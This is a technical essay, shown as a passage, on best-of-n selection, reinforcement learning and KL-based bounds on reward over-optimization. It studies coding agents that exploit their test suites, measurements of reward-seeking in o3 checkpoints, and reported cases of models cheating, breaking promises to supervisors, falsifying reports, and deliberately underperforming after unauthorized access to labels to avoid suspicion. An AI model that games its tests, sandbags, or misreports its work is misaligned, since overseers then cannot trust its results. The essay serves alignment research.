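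The accumulated tilt can't account for these gains. Zhang and Zhang used β = 0.01, so a single ideal round would already have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰. They suggest that replacing the reference helps in practice because it resets their method's weighting, which favors the correct answers that have gained least relative to the reference. Extra optimization is less risky in mathematics than with a reward model, because the check is close to what people want. However, the check gives little information about harms outside the final answer.

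### A best-of-K guarantee for the trained model

Zhang and Zhang also prove a bound that involves three distributions. The sampler writes the training answers, the reference is the starting point for the KL penalty, and the learner is the model in training. The sampler may be an older copy of the learner. For rewards between 0 and 1, and m training answers per prompt with m at least K + 1, the bound is

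best-of-K reward from the sampler − average reward of the learner ≤ β·(log m + Γ) + C·L.

L is the training loss, which is zero when the learner matches the exponential tilt of the reference. C is an upper bound on the ratio of the learner's probability to the sampler's probability for any answer.

Γ measures the mismatch between the reference and the sampler. For each prompt, the spread is the difference between the largest and smallest values, over all answers, of the log ratio of the reference's probability to the sampler's. Γ is an upper limit on this spread over all prompts, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Γ is needed because the KL penalty pulls the learner towards the reference, while the bound compares the learner with the best answers from the sampler.

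With β = 0.01 and m = 8, as in Zhang and Zhang's experiments, and with L and Γ both zero, the learner's success rate is at most 2.1 percentage points below that of best-of-7 from the sampler. A mismatch between the sampler and the reference can weaken this bound. If the log-probabilities of two long answers shift relative to each other by 0.02 per word fragment over 1,000 fragments, Γ is at least 20 and the allowed gap grows to 22 points. In their main experiments, the sampler was synced with the learner every 8 updates but the reference only every 160, so the sampler and the reference usually differed.

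When the reference is updated and every round is exact, the average reward of a single answer after T rounds is provably at most β·(log K)/T below that of best-of-K from the original model. With β = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the gap is at most 0.69 after one round and 0.069 after ten.

Both results guarantee a minimum reward, whereas the cost bounds for best-of-n and quantilizers limit harm. If the reward is a flawed proxy, a high minimum reward does not limit harm. For any fixed K, after enough rounds, single answers from the updated model score nearly as well as best-of-K from the original model, or better. This includes values of K large enough to select mostly for the proxy's errors.

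In one run, a single answer from the trained model was correct 46.6 percent of the time. The original model had a 38.6 percent chance of giving at least one correct answer in four draws and a 47.4 percent chance in eight, so one answer from the trained model was almost as likely to be correct as the original's best-of-8 answer chosen by a perfect checker. Best-of-8 diverges from the original model by at most 1.2 nats, but reinforcement learning may have moved the trained model much further, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

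## WebGPT: reinforcement learning and best-of-64 against one reward model

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) made an early direct comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning, using one reward model for both. They trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-based browser and citing what they found. The system is long out of date, but the experiment's design is useful because it applied best-of-n both to a model that had never been trained on the reward model and to the same model after reinforcement learning.

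### The samplers and the results

Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors answered about 6,000 questions in the browser, and Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate their commands and answers, which produced the cloned model. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model on about 16,000 of them. The difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that one beats the other, so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of comparisons.

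The cloned model had hardly been optimized against this reward model. Nakano and colleagues did use the reward model's scores, along with human judgements, to decide when to stop the imitation training, but this probably mattered little. They considered at most 12 passes through the data, and picking one of 12 checkpoints can't make any answer more than 12 times as likely as its average across them.

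WebGPT used reinforcement learning to train the cloned model further against the reward model, with a KL penalty towards the cloned model. Training of the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, stopped when its KL divergence from the cloned model was about 12 nats, summed over a whole session of browsing and answering. WebGPT then applied best-of-64 to both the cloned model and the reinforcement-learned model, selecting with the same reward model.

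| Method | Human judgement | KL from its own sampler (nats) | KL from the cloned model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 from the cloned model | Preferred to the cloned model 68% of the time | at most 3.17 | at most 3.17 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | Preferred to the cloned model 58% of the time | 0 | about 12 |
| Best-of-64 from the reinforcement-learned model | Little better than best-of-64 from the cloned model | at most 3.17 | over 12 if training gave an exponential tilt |

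Nakano and colleagues report uncertainty only as error bars of one standard error on their charts. With 300 comparisons per method, the standard errors would be just under 3 percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish 68 from 58 percent, but might not be precise enough to detect a small benefit from combining the methods. The judgements were also noisy, since two contractors agreed on the better answer only 73 percent of the time.

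The divergence formula gives 3.17 nats for best-of-64 from either model, but selection helped the cloned model more than the reinforcement-learned one. On the reward model's scale, a 68 percent preference corresponds to a gain of 0.75 points and a 58 percent preference to a gain of 0.32. If the two best-of-64 methods were equally good, selection added 0.75 points to the cloned model and about 0.43 to the reinforcement-learned one.

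OpenAI left reinforcement learning out of the final system, which used best-of-64 from the cloned model. People preferred the system's answers to the contractors' own 56 percent of the time. The bounds on best-of-64 cover nearly all of this system's optimization against the reward model. If OpenAI had deployed reinforcement learning followed by best-of-64, the bounds would have covered only the best-of-64 step.

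### Why the gains did not add up

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning. It used more computation per question, could visit many websites before choosing an answer, and needed no tuning. The reward model may also have been better suited to best-of-64, because most of the answers in its training data came from cloned models and from best-of-n.

The extra computation and the hindsight can't explain why combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 failed to do better, because the combination also had 64 attempts. Nakano and colleagues point to two other causes: both steps optimized the same reward model, which is easy to over-optimize, and reinforcement learning had made the model's answers less varied, leaving less to choose from.

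Loss of variety matters because best-of-n can only benefit from differences among the candidates. If a sampler's scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-64 raises the average score by about 2.3 standard deviations. Training that halves the spread of the scores halves this gain, while the KL divergence of best-of-64 from its sampler stays the same. Reinforcement learning often narrows the distribution of scores, whereas an ideal exponential tilt would shift a normal distribution without narrowing it.

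Human preferences alone can't distinguish loss of variety from over-optimization. If reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers, best-of-64 should have raised the reward model's score less than it did without reinforcement learning. If the problem was over-optimization, the score should have risen about as much, but people should not have liked the answers correspondingly more. Both problems could also have occurred together.

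The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's training data either. A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, predicted human preferences well for best-of-n from the cloned model, but Nakano and colleagues endorse its predictions only for cases without reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning produced answers unlike those in the comparisons. However, the reinforcement-learned model had also moved much further from the cloned model than best-of-64 had, so distance alone could explain the result. To separate these explanations, one would have to retrain the reward model on the reinforcement-learned model's answers and repeat the experiment.

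Another useful test would be to select among the reinforcement-learned model's answers with an independent reward model. If that helped much more than selecting with the original reward model, shared errors would be the more likely explanation.

Nakano and colleagues also proposed adapting reinforcement learning to the selection that follows it. *InfAlign* (2024) does this by transforming the rewards before training. The transformations that work best when users see a single answer were suboptimal for best-of-4. An exponential transformation, which puts most of the weight on the highest-ranked answers, was close to the best. A model trained this way should benefit more from selection, but if the same proxy is used for both training and selection, its errors on the highest-ranked answers also matter more.

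### A bound that depends on the sampler

Loss of variety and unfamiliar answers both have counterparts in a theorem from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. The theorem compares best-of-n with a *comparator*, any distribution of answers that we would like to match. The *regret* is the comparator's average true reward minus that of best-of-n. For one prompt, with true rewards and proxy scores both between 0 and R,

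regret ≲ R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²),

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The bound applies once n is at least a constant times C · log(R/ε). It contains two quantities that depend on the sampler:

- ε² is the average squared difference between the proxy's score and the true reward, taken over the sampler's own answers.
- C, the coverage coefficient, is the average over the comparator's answers of the comparator's probability divided by the sampler's. It is small when the sampler often produces the answers that the comparator favours.

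The first term falls as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises with n and follows from the cost bound for best-of-n. Squared error is never negative, so we can treat it as a cost. Selection can multiply its average by at most n, from ε² to n · ε², so the average absolute error is at most √n · ε.

Training on the proxy can change both quantities even if the reward model stays fixed. In the two-medicines example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model gives confident wrong answers a score of 1 when their true value is 0. It gives every other answer its true value, which is below 1. The average squared error then equals the share of confident wrong answers. If the comparator gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the sampler, C is 1 divided by the share of correct answers.

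| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48% | 60% |
| Coverage coefficient C | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Average squared error ε² | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Second term for best-of-4 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

Training improved coverage slightly, but it increased the average squared error 7.5-fold. Ignoring constants, the n that minimizes the bound fell by more than half. A developer who chose n by testing the original model could therefore be using too large an n for the trained one.

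Training can also have the opposite effects. If it raises the share of correct answers from 1 to 50 percent, C falls from 100 to 2, and far fewer draws are enough. If it mainly removes answers that the proxy scores wrongly, ε² falls. Loss of variety makes coverage worse when the sampler has nearly stopped giving answers that the comparator gives fairly often. For example, if the comparator gives one kind of answer 10 percent of the time and the sampler gives it once in 10,000 times, that kind alone adds at least 100 to C. The loss doesn't matter if the remaining answers are just as good, because we can choose a comparator that uses only those.

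If training made no answer more than T times as likely as it was under the cloned model, it raised ε² by at most a factor of T. The second term is then at most √(n · T · ε²), with ε² measured on the cloned model's answers. Reinforcement learning provides no useful T in general, so a low error on the cloned model's answers is weak evidence of a low error on the trained model's answers.

The paper proves that every selection method has a regret of at least a quarter of √(C · ε²) in some cases, so some dependence on ε and C is unavoidable. Best-of-n can do worse than this lower bound: even with the best choice of n, its regret in some cases is of order ε^(2/3), or 0.046 for an error of 0.01, where the lower bound is of order 0.01. The paper's alternative algorithm reaches the lower bound by making answers likelier in proportion to how far their scores exceed a threshold. Its guarantee does not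 get worse as n grows, but it depends on the same ε and C, and so just as much on the sampler.

WebGPT's results are preference rates, which depend more on the order of scores than on their size. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) analyse best-of-n by how often its answer beats one from the sampler. They define the proxy's error, δ, as the share of answer pairs from the sampler that the proxy puts in the wrong order. A pair counts as half an error if it is tied under either the proxy or the true reward, but not both. With this measure, a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

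The proxy's error rate still depends on the sampler. In the medicine example, if confident wrong answers are the worst but the proxy ranks them first, it misorders 4 percent of the original model's pairs and 26 percent of the trained model's. The part of the bound that comes from proxy errors grows at least as fast as n · δ. For best-of-64, the bound is therefore informative only if the reward model misorders fewer than about 1 in 64 pairs, which is hard to achieve with labels as noisy as WebGPT's.

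Large n can still cause over-optimization, so Sriraman and Block propose drawing n answers and returning a random one from the top 1/M. This is a sampled quantilizer with q = 1/M. Its error term is proportional to M · δ and no longer grows with n.

### What softening repairs

Soft best-of-n, which weights each candidate by exp(score/β), also limits selection without limiting the number of draws. A smaller β brings it closer to ordinary best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for scores between 0 and R, its KL divergence from the sampler is at most

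log( n / (1 + (n−1) · exp(−R/β)) ).

The fraction inside the logarithm is also an upper bound on the density ratio. A candidate is most likely to be selected when it scores R and the other n−1 candidates score 0, and its probability of selection is then 1/(1 + (n−1) · exp(−R/β)). The answer could be any of the n draws, so multiplying this probability by n gives the fraction.

With 64 draws, R = 1 and β = 1, this fraction is 2.6, compared with 64 for ordinary best-of-n. At these values of R and β, it never exceeds e (about 2.7), however many answers the developer draws. If β is 0.1, the fraction for 64 draws is almost 64, and softening adds almost no protection.

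Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret relative to the best possible answers. For ordinary best-of-n, their bound uses the reward model's largest error on any answer. For soft best-of-n, it uses a weighted average of the squared errors over the sampler's answers, which approaches the plain average as β grows. The soft bound also has an extra term, β · log(1/p), where p is the sampler's probability of giving a truly best answer. If p is 1 percent and β is 0.1, this term is 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Softening is therefore worthwhile only if the reward model's worst errors are much larger than its typical ones. With a perfect reward model, ordinary best-of-n has the better guarantee.

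To test this, Aminian and colleagues (ICLR 2026) generated answers to safety prompts with Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, and used a language model to judge their true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell when n was large, and softening reduced the decline. They conclude that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

Softening limits the errors that the latest round of selection can add, but it doesn't remove errors that the sampler has already learned. In the medicine example, the trained model gives a confident wrong answer 15 percent of the time before any selection, and soft best-of-64 with β = 1 could raise this to about 32 percent if all the other answers scored close to 0.

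### Later comparisons of a model and its successor

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) comes close to the independent test that WebGPT lacked. It applied best-of-16 to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and to a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The training reward used an object detector to check whether an image contained the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions. A separate model that reads both images and text selected among the 16 samples. The table gives the share of correct images for 398 new prompts, counting an image as correct only if two automatic judges both accepted it.

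| Model | One image | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 77.8% |

Best-of-16 roughly doubled the original model's odds of producing a correct image and raised the trained model's odds by about 65 percent. Training still helped when combined with selection, as best-of-16 from the trained model did 19 points better than best-of-16 from the original. In WebGPT, training added little once best-of-64 was in use. The independent selector may be one reason for the difference, but the task and the models also differed, so the comparison can't establish why training helped so little in WebGPT.

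The trained model had lost some variety. By Bhatnagar's measure, 32 of its images for one prompt counted as 3.1 clearly different ones, compared with 4.3 for the original model. Its coverage of correct images still improved on many prompts. For prompts that specified one object's position relative to another, a person found a correct image among eight from the original model only 52 percent of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92 percent of the time. Training can therefore reduce variety and still improve coverage if it concentrates the sampler on correct images.

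Bhatnagar also used the training reward to select from 16 of the original model's images, on the 258 prompts with objects that the reward could recognize. The selected images were correct 43.2 percent of the time, compared with 46.0 percent for the separate selector and 54.6 percent for a single image from the trained model.

These percentages depend on automatic judges, which can share the errors of a reward or a selector. The judge most like the selector accepted 35 percent of the wrong images that best-of-16 had chosen from the original model, but only 19 percent of the wrong single images from the trained model. Bhatnagar's explanation is that the selector had favoured wrong images with faults that such models miss. People found 70.4 percent of the best-of-16 images from the original model correct and 75.9 percent of the single images from the trained model, a difference of 5.5 points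 (95 percent interval 0.8 to 10.3).

In related work that Bhatnagar describes, Wang and Ying used the evaluation metric itself to select images from the original model and from versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning shrank or reversed when n was large.

Similar evidence exists for language models, though it mostly concerns the best of many attempts, not the answer an imperfect proxy would choose. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites a finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning typically improves the first attempt but reduces variety, which lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. In mathematics, the original model caught up somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

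*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) found a much longer-lasting benefit for models that write code to draw pictures. Further reinforcement learning raised the best score at every n tested. The advantage shrank as n grew, but extrapolation suggested that it would last until between a million and 100 million attempts. These figures measure only what later training added, because the baseline was an early checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run.

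## Coding agents selected by the tests they were trained on

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits programs. Its developers can use the same automated test suite twice, first as the reward in reinforcement learning and then to choose among finished programs. Each program either passes or fails, so it is easy to calculate how the training affects the later selection.

A program can pass because it is correct or because it exploits the tests, for example by recognizing the test inputs and returning stored answers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists such hardcoding among the unintended things current AI systems routinely do to score well. If each exploit has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the base cost is the chance that a single sample passes by exploiting the tests.

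### Sixteen draws before and after training

In an invented example, the original sampler writes a correct program for some task 1 percent of the time and an exploit 0.01 percent of the time. After training on the tests, it writes a correct program 50 percent of the time and an exploit 30 percent of the time. In both cases, best-of-16 returns a random passing program if any of the 16 samples passes, and otherwise a random failing one.

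| | Original sampler | After training on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that pass | 1.01% | 80% |
| Exploits among passing samples | 1.0% | 37.5% |
| Chance that best-of-16 returns an exploit | 0.15% | 37.5% |
| Limit on that chance (16 × base cost) | 0.0016 | 4.8 |
| KL of best-of-16 from its own sampler (nats) | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The n-fold cost bound is close to the truth for the original sampler but uninformative for the trained one.

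The divergence, meanwhile, has fallen. If a sampler passes with probability s, best-of-n passes with probability S = 1 − (1−s)ⁿ, and the exact divergence is

KL = S · log(S/s) + (1−S) · log((1−S)/(1−s)).

The trained sampler almost never fails 16 times in a row, so S is practically 1. The divergence is then log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, because selection only has to remove the 20 percent of programs that fail. The original sampler's divergence is also small, because in 85 percent of cases all 16 of its programs fail and best-of-16 has no basis for choosing among them. A sampler that passes 10 percent of the time would have a divergence of 1.42 nats, so the divergence rises and then falls as training increases the pass rate. The general formula gives an upper limit of 1.84 nats throughout training.

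Best-of-16 sampling from the trained model diverges much more from the original sampler than from the trained model itself. It returns correct programs 62.5 percent of the time and exploits 37.5 percent of the time. The shift in probability among correct programs, exploits and failures alone puts it 5.67 nats from the original sampler. Exploits are 3,750 times as likely as in the original.

### Why more samples don't remove exploits

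Drawing more programs makes it likelier that one passes, but the tests can't tell a correct program from an exploit. Among the passing programs, best-of-n therefore chooses exploits in the same proportion as the sampler writes them. If the sampler writes exploits with probability e, then

chance of returning an exploit = (e/s) · (1 − (1−s)ⁿ).

Only the second factor depends on n. With 64 draws from the original sampler, best-of-n returns a passing program 48 percent of the time and an exploit 0.47 percent of the time. With 1,024 draws, it almost always returns a passing program, and it returns an exploit 0.99 percent of the time. In both cases, 0.99 percent of the passing programs it returns are exploits, and the share is the same for an agent that keeps trying until the tests pass.

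The trained sampler is far more dangerous to select from than the original, even though selection can multiply its exploit rate by at most 1/s, or 1.25, for any n, compared with 99 for the original.

Across a mixture of tasks, more samples can even raise the share of exploits. Suppose the original sampler solves half of the tasks honestly 2 percent of the time and can't solve the other half at all, perhaps because those tests contain a mistake. On every task it writes an exploit 0.01 percent of the time. Its average rates are the same as before, but the share of exploits now depends on n:

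| Draws (n) | Exploits among the passing programs returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 16 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 39% |

Best-of-n soon finds a correct program for each solvable task, after which more samples change little. The only programs that pass the tests for the impossible tasks are exploits, and best-of-n finds them when n is large enough. A developer who sees the pass rate climb with n might mistake this for progress on hard problems.

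### How training can favour exploits

For a single task, ideal training on a pass/fail reward wouldn't change the share of exploits among passing outputs either, because it keeps those outputs in their original proportions. That share can rise from 1 percent to 37.5 percent on one task only if training departs from the ideal.

This can happen when some tasks have no honest solution. Ideal training on the mixture above would end with exploits on nearly all of the impossible tasks, which are about half of the total. A real model also generalizes across tasks, so habits it learned on impossible tasks could appear on solvable ones.

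Training can also favour whichever passing answer is already the most common. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a LessWrong post about how a model's starting point shapes its later training, describes this as "rich-get-richer dynamics". It already appears in the simplest version of policy-gradient training, the family of methods that make sampled answers likelier in proportion to their reward. If every answer has its own adjustable log-weight, the expected update to that weight is proportional to

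probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward).

Suppose the correct 1 percent consists of 1,000 programs, each with a probability of 0.001 percent, while the exploit is always the same short trick, with a probability of 0.01 percent. The trick's log-weight then rises ten times as fast as any correct program's, and the trick eventually takes nearly all the probability. A hundred-to-one initial advantage for correct programs therefore isn't enough to predict the outcome. This example may overstate the danger, because language models don't adjust each answer separately and correct programs that share a method would reinforce one another.

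A more general way to follow such changes comes from evolutionary biology. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes within its members. If training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor w, which averages 1 over the starting distribution, the part due to selection is

change in the average trait = covariance of w and the trait.

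When every failing program is discarded, the covariance for the trait of being an exploit is e·(1−s)/s, where e is the share of programs that are exploits and s is the share that pass. In the original sampler, this is 0.98 percentage points, which raises the exploit rate from 0.01 to 0.99 percent, the share of exploits among passing programs. The covariance is positive whenever exploits pass more often than the average program, even if nearly all passing programs are correct.

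*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with checkable answers. The traits were features of the model's internal activity, identified with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate components. At the start, one feature was positively correlated with reward and one negatively, and a third was a neutral control. The experiment kept the trait scores themselves from changing, so that only selection could alter the averages, and the equation's cumulative prediction closely tracked the measured change. The initial correlation matched the direction of the change but didn't determine its size or path. These results support the accounting, but none of the three features was an exploit, and a correlation measured before training would not have been enough to predict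 an exploit rate.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it across several training pipelines and models. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

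A calculation makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a training budget can multiply the odds of a behaviour by e¹⁰, about 22,000, if every task rewards it. If all the tasks are of one kind, the odds of a trick that works only on that kind grow as much as the odds of a general habit of working out what the grader checks. If the developer divides the same budget equally among ten kinds of task, the odds of each such trick grow only by a factor of e, about 2.7, while the odds of the general habit still grow by e¹⁰. The habit can then become more common than any of the tricks, even if it started about 8,000 times rarer.

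*Physics of RL*, an online post, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out rarer and still dominate after training, provided the training is diverse enough. Varied training is usually recommended as a cure for narrow tricks, and it probably does cure many of them. But it may replace them with a general tendency to look for weaknesses in any test, and a model with that tendency would have a high base cost even on suites it was never trained on.

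### Measurements during reinforcement learning

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, which it defines as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The study uses checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, before any safety training. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which is a particular way of getting a high score. A model can learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well while it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

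Ordinary tests can't separate a reward-seeker from a model that wants to help, because both write good code when the grader rewards good code. The experiment therefore changed what the model believed:

1. Højmark and colleagues wrote fictional documents, such as news articles and style guides, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
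3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the style in question. The difference in the grader's favour is the grader gap.

The contrast between two authorities is essential because, in preliminary trials with only one, models inferred that users probably liked any style the grader favored. Adopting that style could then be a way of serving the user.

In the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and the other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over the task sets, the grader gap against each of the other authorities grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, while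 the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on a set of more realistic agentic exercises.

One task then made the model choose between honesty and finishing the job, because it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that the job required. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

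| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The documents may have affected more than beliefs about the grader, since at the early checkpoint both versions lowered promise-breaking well below its previous rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient. This could explain why both rates fell, but not why the gap between them was so much larger later in training.

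Because the checkpoints come from one run, they differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they have had. Comparing them isolates the effect of training far better than comparing finished products would. But the experiment doesn't give the before-and-after exploit rates needed to apply the cost bound, because it measured how far the model would follow the fictional grader in the documents, not how often the model exploited the tests it had trained on. If the tests are good, a model can have a large grader gap and still have a low exploit rate.

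Højmark and colleagues tested two o3 checkpoints in scenarios chosen to bring out behaviour aimed at real or apparent graders. The checkpoints took a final action targeting the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts and reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent. These narrow ranges don't suggest a steep rise between the two checkpoints. Because the scenarios were chosen this way, the percentages are not estimates of e for everyday programming.

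Højmark and colleagues also summarize reports by Anthropic and the evaluation organization METR. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same agent setup. The models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training on the tests. Anthropic studied Claude Fable 5 during training and found that the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this difference grew as training went on. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Some of the reward therefore depended on representing the grader, but the fall doesn't measure how many answers were exploits.

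Detected rates may also be too low. In another case from Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An auditor who looked only for implausibly good results would have missed the unauthorized access.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication using the contrastive method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It found no increase in reward-seeking, even though these checkpoints isolate the reinforcement learning stage more cleanly than the o3 checkpoints do. Both results can be right, since the o3 run may have involved more reinforcement learning or different tasks, and models may also differ in how readily they recall the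 fictional documents when they write code. Still, the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that every model trained on tests becomes a reward-seeker.

Deliberately training models to cheat does widen the grader gap substantially. Redwood Research had trained two open models to exploit their tests, and Højmark and colleagues compared them with the unmodified versions. For one choice of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The comparison isolates the effect of learning to cheat, but it doesn't show how often cheating emerges unintentionally, because these models were trained to cheat on purpose.

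### Repairing the tests

The obvious remedy is to fix the tests, but its effect depends on whether the developer has already trained on the faulty ones. Suppose a repair makes the suite reject nine out of ten exploits and no correct programs. If the developer selects from the original sampler, exploits make up 0.1 percent of passing programs. If the developer has already trained on the faulty suite and repairs it only for the final selection, the trained sampler still writes exploits that pass the repaired suite 3 percent of the time and correct programs 50 percent of the time, so exploits make up 5.7 percent of passing programs. The repair helps a great deal in both cases, but the share of exploits is almost 57 times as high when the repair comes after training.

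Further training on the repaired suite removes the exploits the suite rejects. Under ideal training on a single task, the surviving exploits keep their 5.7 percent share, because they pass just as correct programs do. A penalty for cheating has the same limitation if it relies on a monitor that catches nine exploits in ten. Real training could do better, since a model penalized for many exploits might also give up similar ones that the monitor misses. It could also do worse, if the model learns which exploits the monitor misses.

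The o3 experiment gives some support to both possibilities. The late checkpoint broke its promise 9 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty and 87 percent of the time under the opposite belief, so changing what a model expects the grader to reward can greatly change its behaviour. A repaired test suite might therefore stop a reward-seeker from cheating wherever it expects the repaired tests, but leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from earlier work on o3, in which training against misbehaviour generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

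Hidden tests, which the agent can't read while it works, make hardcoding harder but are not a complete defence. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about a hidden test suite.

Developers can also change how they describe the task during training. In inoculation prompting, the prompt presents exploits as acceptable in that setting, so a model rewarded for one doesn't learn that it is defying its developers. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents cheating from spreading into other kinds of misbehaviour but can still generalize in undesirable ways. The tests still reward exploits, so a developer who later uses the same tests for best-of-n needs to know how many passing programs are real solutions.

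## Which distribution to measure optimization from

In the coding example, the output of best-of-16 from the trained sampler is 0.22 nats from that sampler and 5.67 nats from the original one. Both figures are correct, but only the larger one includes the effect of training on the tests. A developer therefore has to choose a reference distribution before reporting how much optimization pressure the tests have exerted.

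### Older attempts to measure optimization

The same problem came up in discussions of intelligence long before anyone ran best-of-n on a language model. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure for any process that pursues a goal. It is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would have occurred without optimization. An outcome in the best thousandth counts as about 10 bits.

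Best-of-n applies an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats of optimization, or 4.9 bits for 16 draws, measured from the sampler's own distribution. If the sampler was itself trained by ten ideal rounds of best-of-2 on the same proxy, the same answers amount to an average of 14.8 bits measured from the original model.

Yudkowsky noticed that people shift the baseline without meaning to. They see little optimization in a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He also discusses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their optimization once, but the program has to search again in every game. Training on a proxy creates a similar ambiguity. Once a trained sampler easily produces high-scoring answers, picking one of them looks like very little optimization.

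*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explicitly assumes a default distribution as its baseline, describing what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A commenter objected that finding this distribution is "the entire problem, basically". For example, the distribution would have to reflect that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley but hard in a desert.

Treating all possible outcomes as equally likely avoids that judgement but gives strange results. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared producing 10 million identical bits, which takes a few lines of code, with producing a pleasant-sounding music file of the same length. Only two outputs solve the first task, so it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, more than the music task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for someone who could only try random outputs. That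 is true, but it means the figure measures difficulty for a random guesser.

*Optimisation Measures* (2023) lists six formal conditions for a good measure, such as giving zero when the average outcome has not improved. It proves that any measure meeting all six is the average gain in utility on some scale. Yudkowsky's measure fails the zero condition because a single random draw scores 1.4 bits on average.

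The post also presents a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up one of the conditions. It defines the amount of optimization as the smallest KL divergence from the default distribution that would achieve an equally good average. With normally distributed scores, best-of-16 diverges by 1.84 nats, but an exponential tilt could achieve the same average with 1.56 nats. Best-of-16 therefore counts as 1.56 nats, and so does a reinforcement learning run that diverges by 12 nats to reach the same average. This is a reasonable way to credit useful optimization, but it is less suitable for safety because the extra divergence it ignores can still make harmful outputs more likely.

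None of these proposals settles on a baseline, because they are meant to cover any agent and any goal. A natural baseline for measuring how far one proxy has moved one model is the model just before the proxy began to influence it. To estimate how much harm to expect, the developer needs a distribution with a known cost, which may be a different one.

### Six candidates

A good reference distribution should not have been trained on the proxy, and there should be evidence from outside the proxy that its cost is low. The developer should be able to compute the probability it assigns to any given answer, because the KL divergence depends on those probabilities. It should also produce useful answers often enough that selection can find them without an enormous density ratio.

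| Reference | Untouched by the proxy | Independent evidence of low cost | Computable probabilities | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint | No | Only from an audit | Yes | Usually the most frequent |
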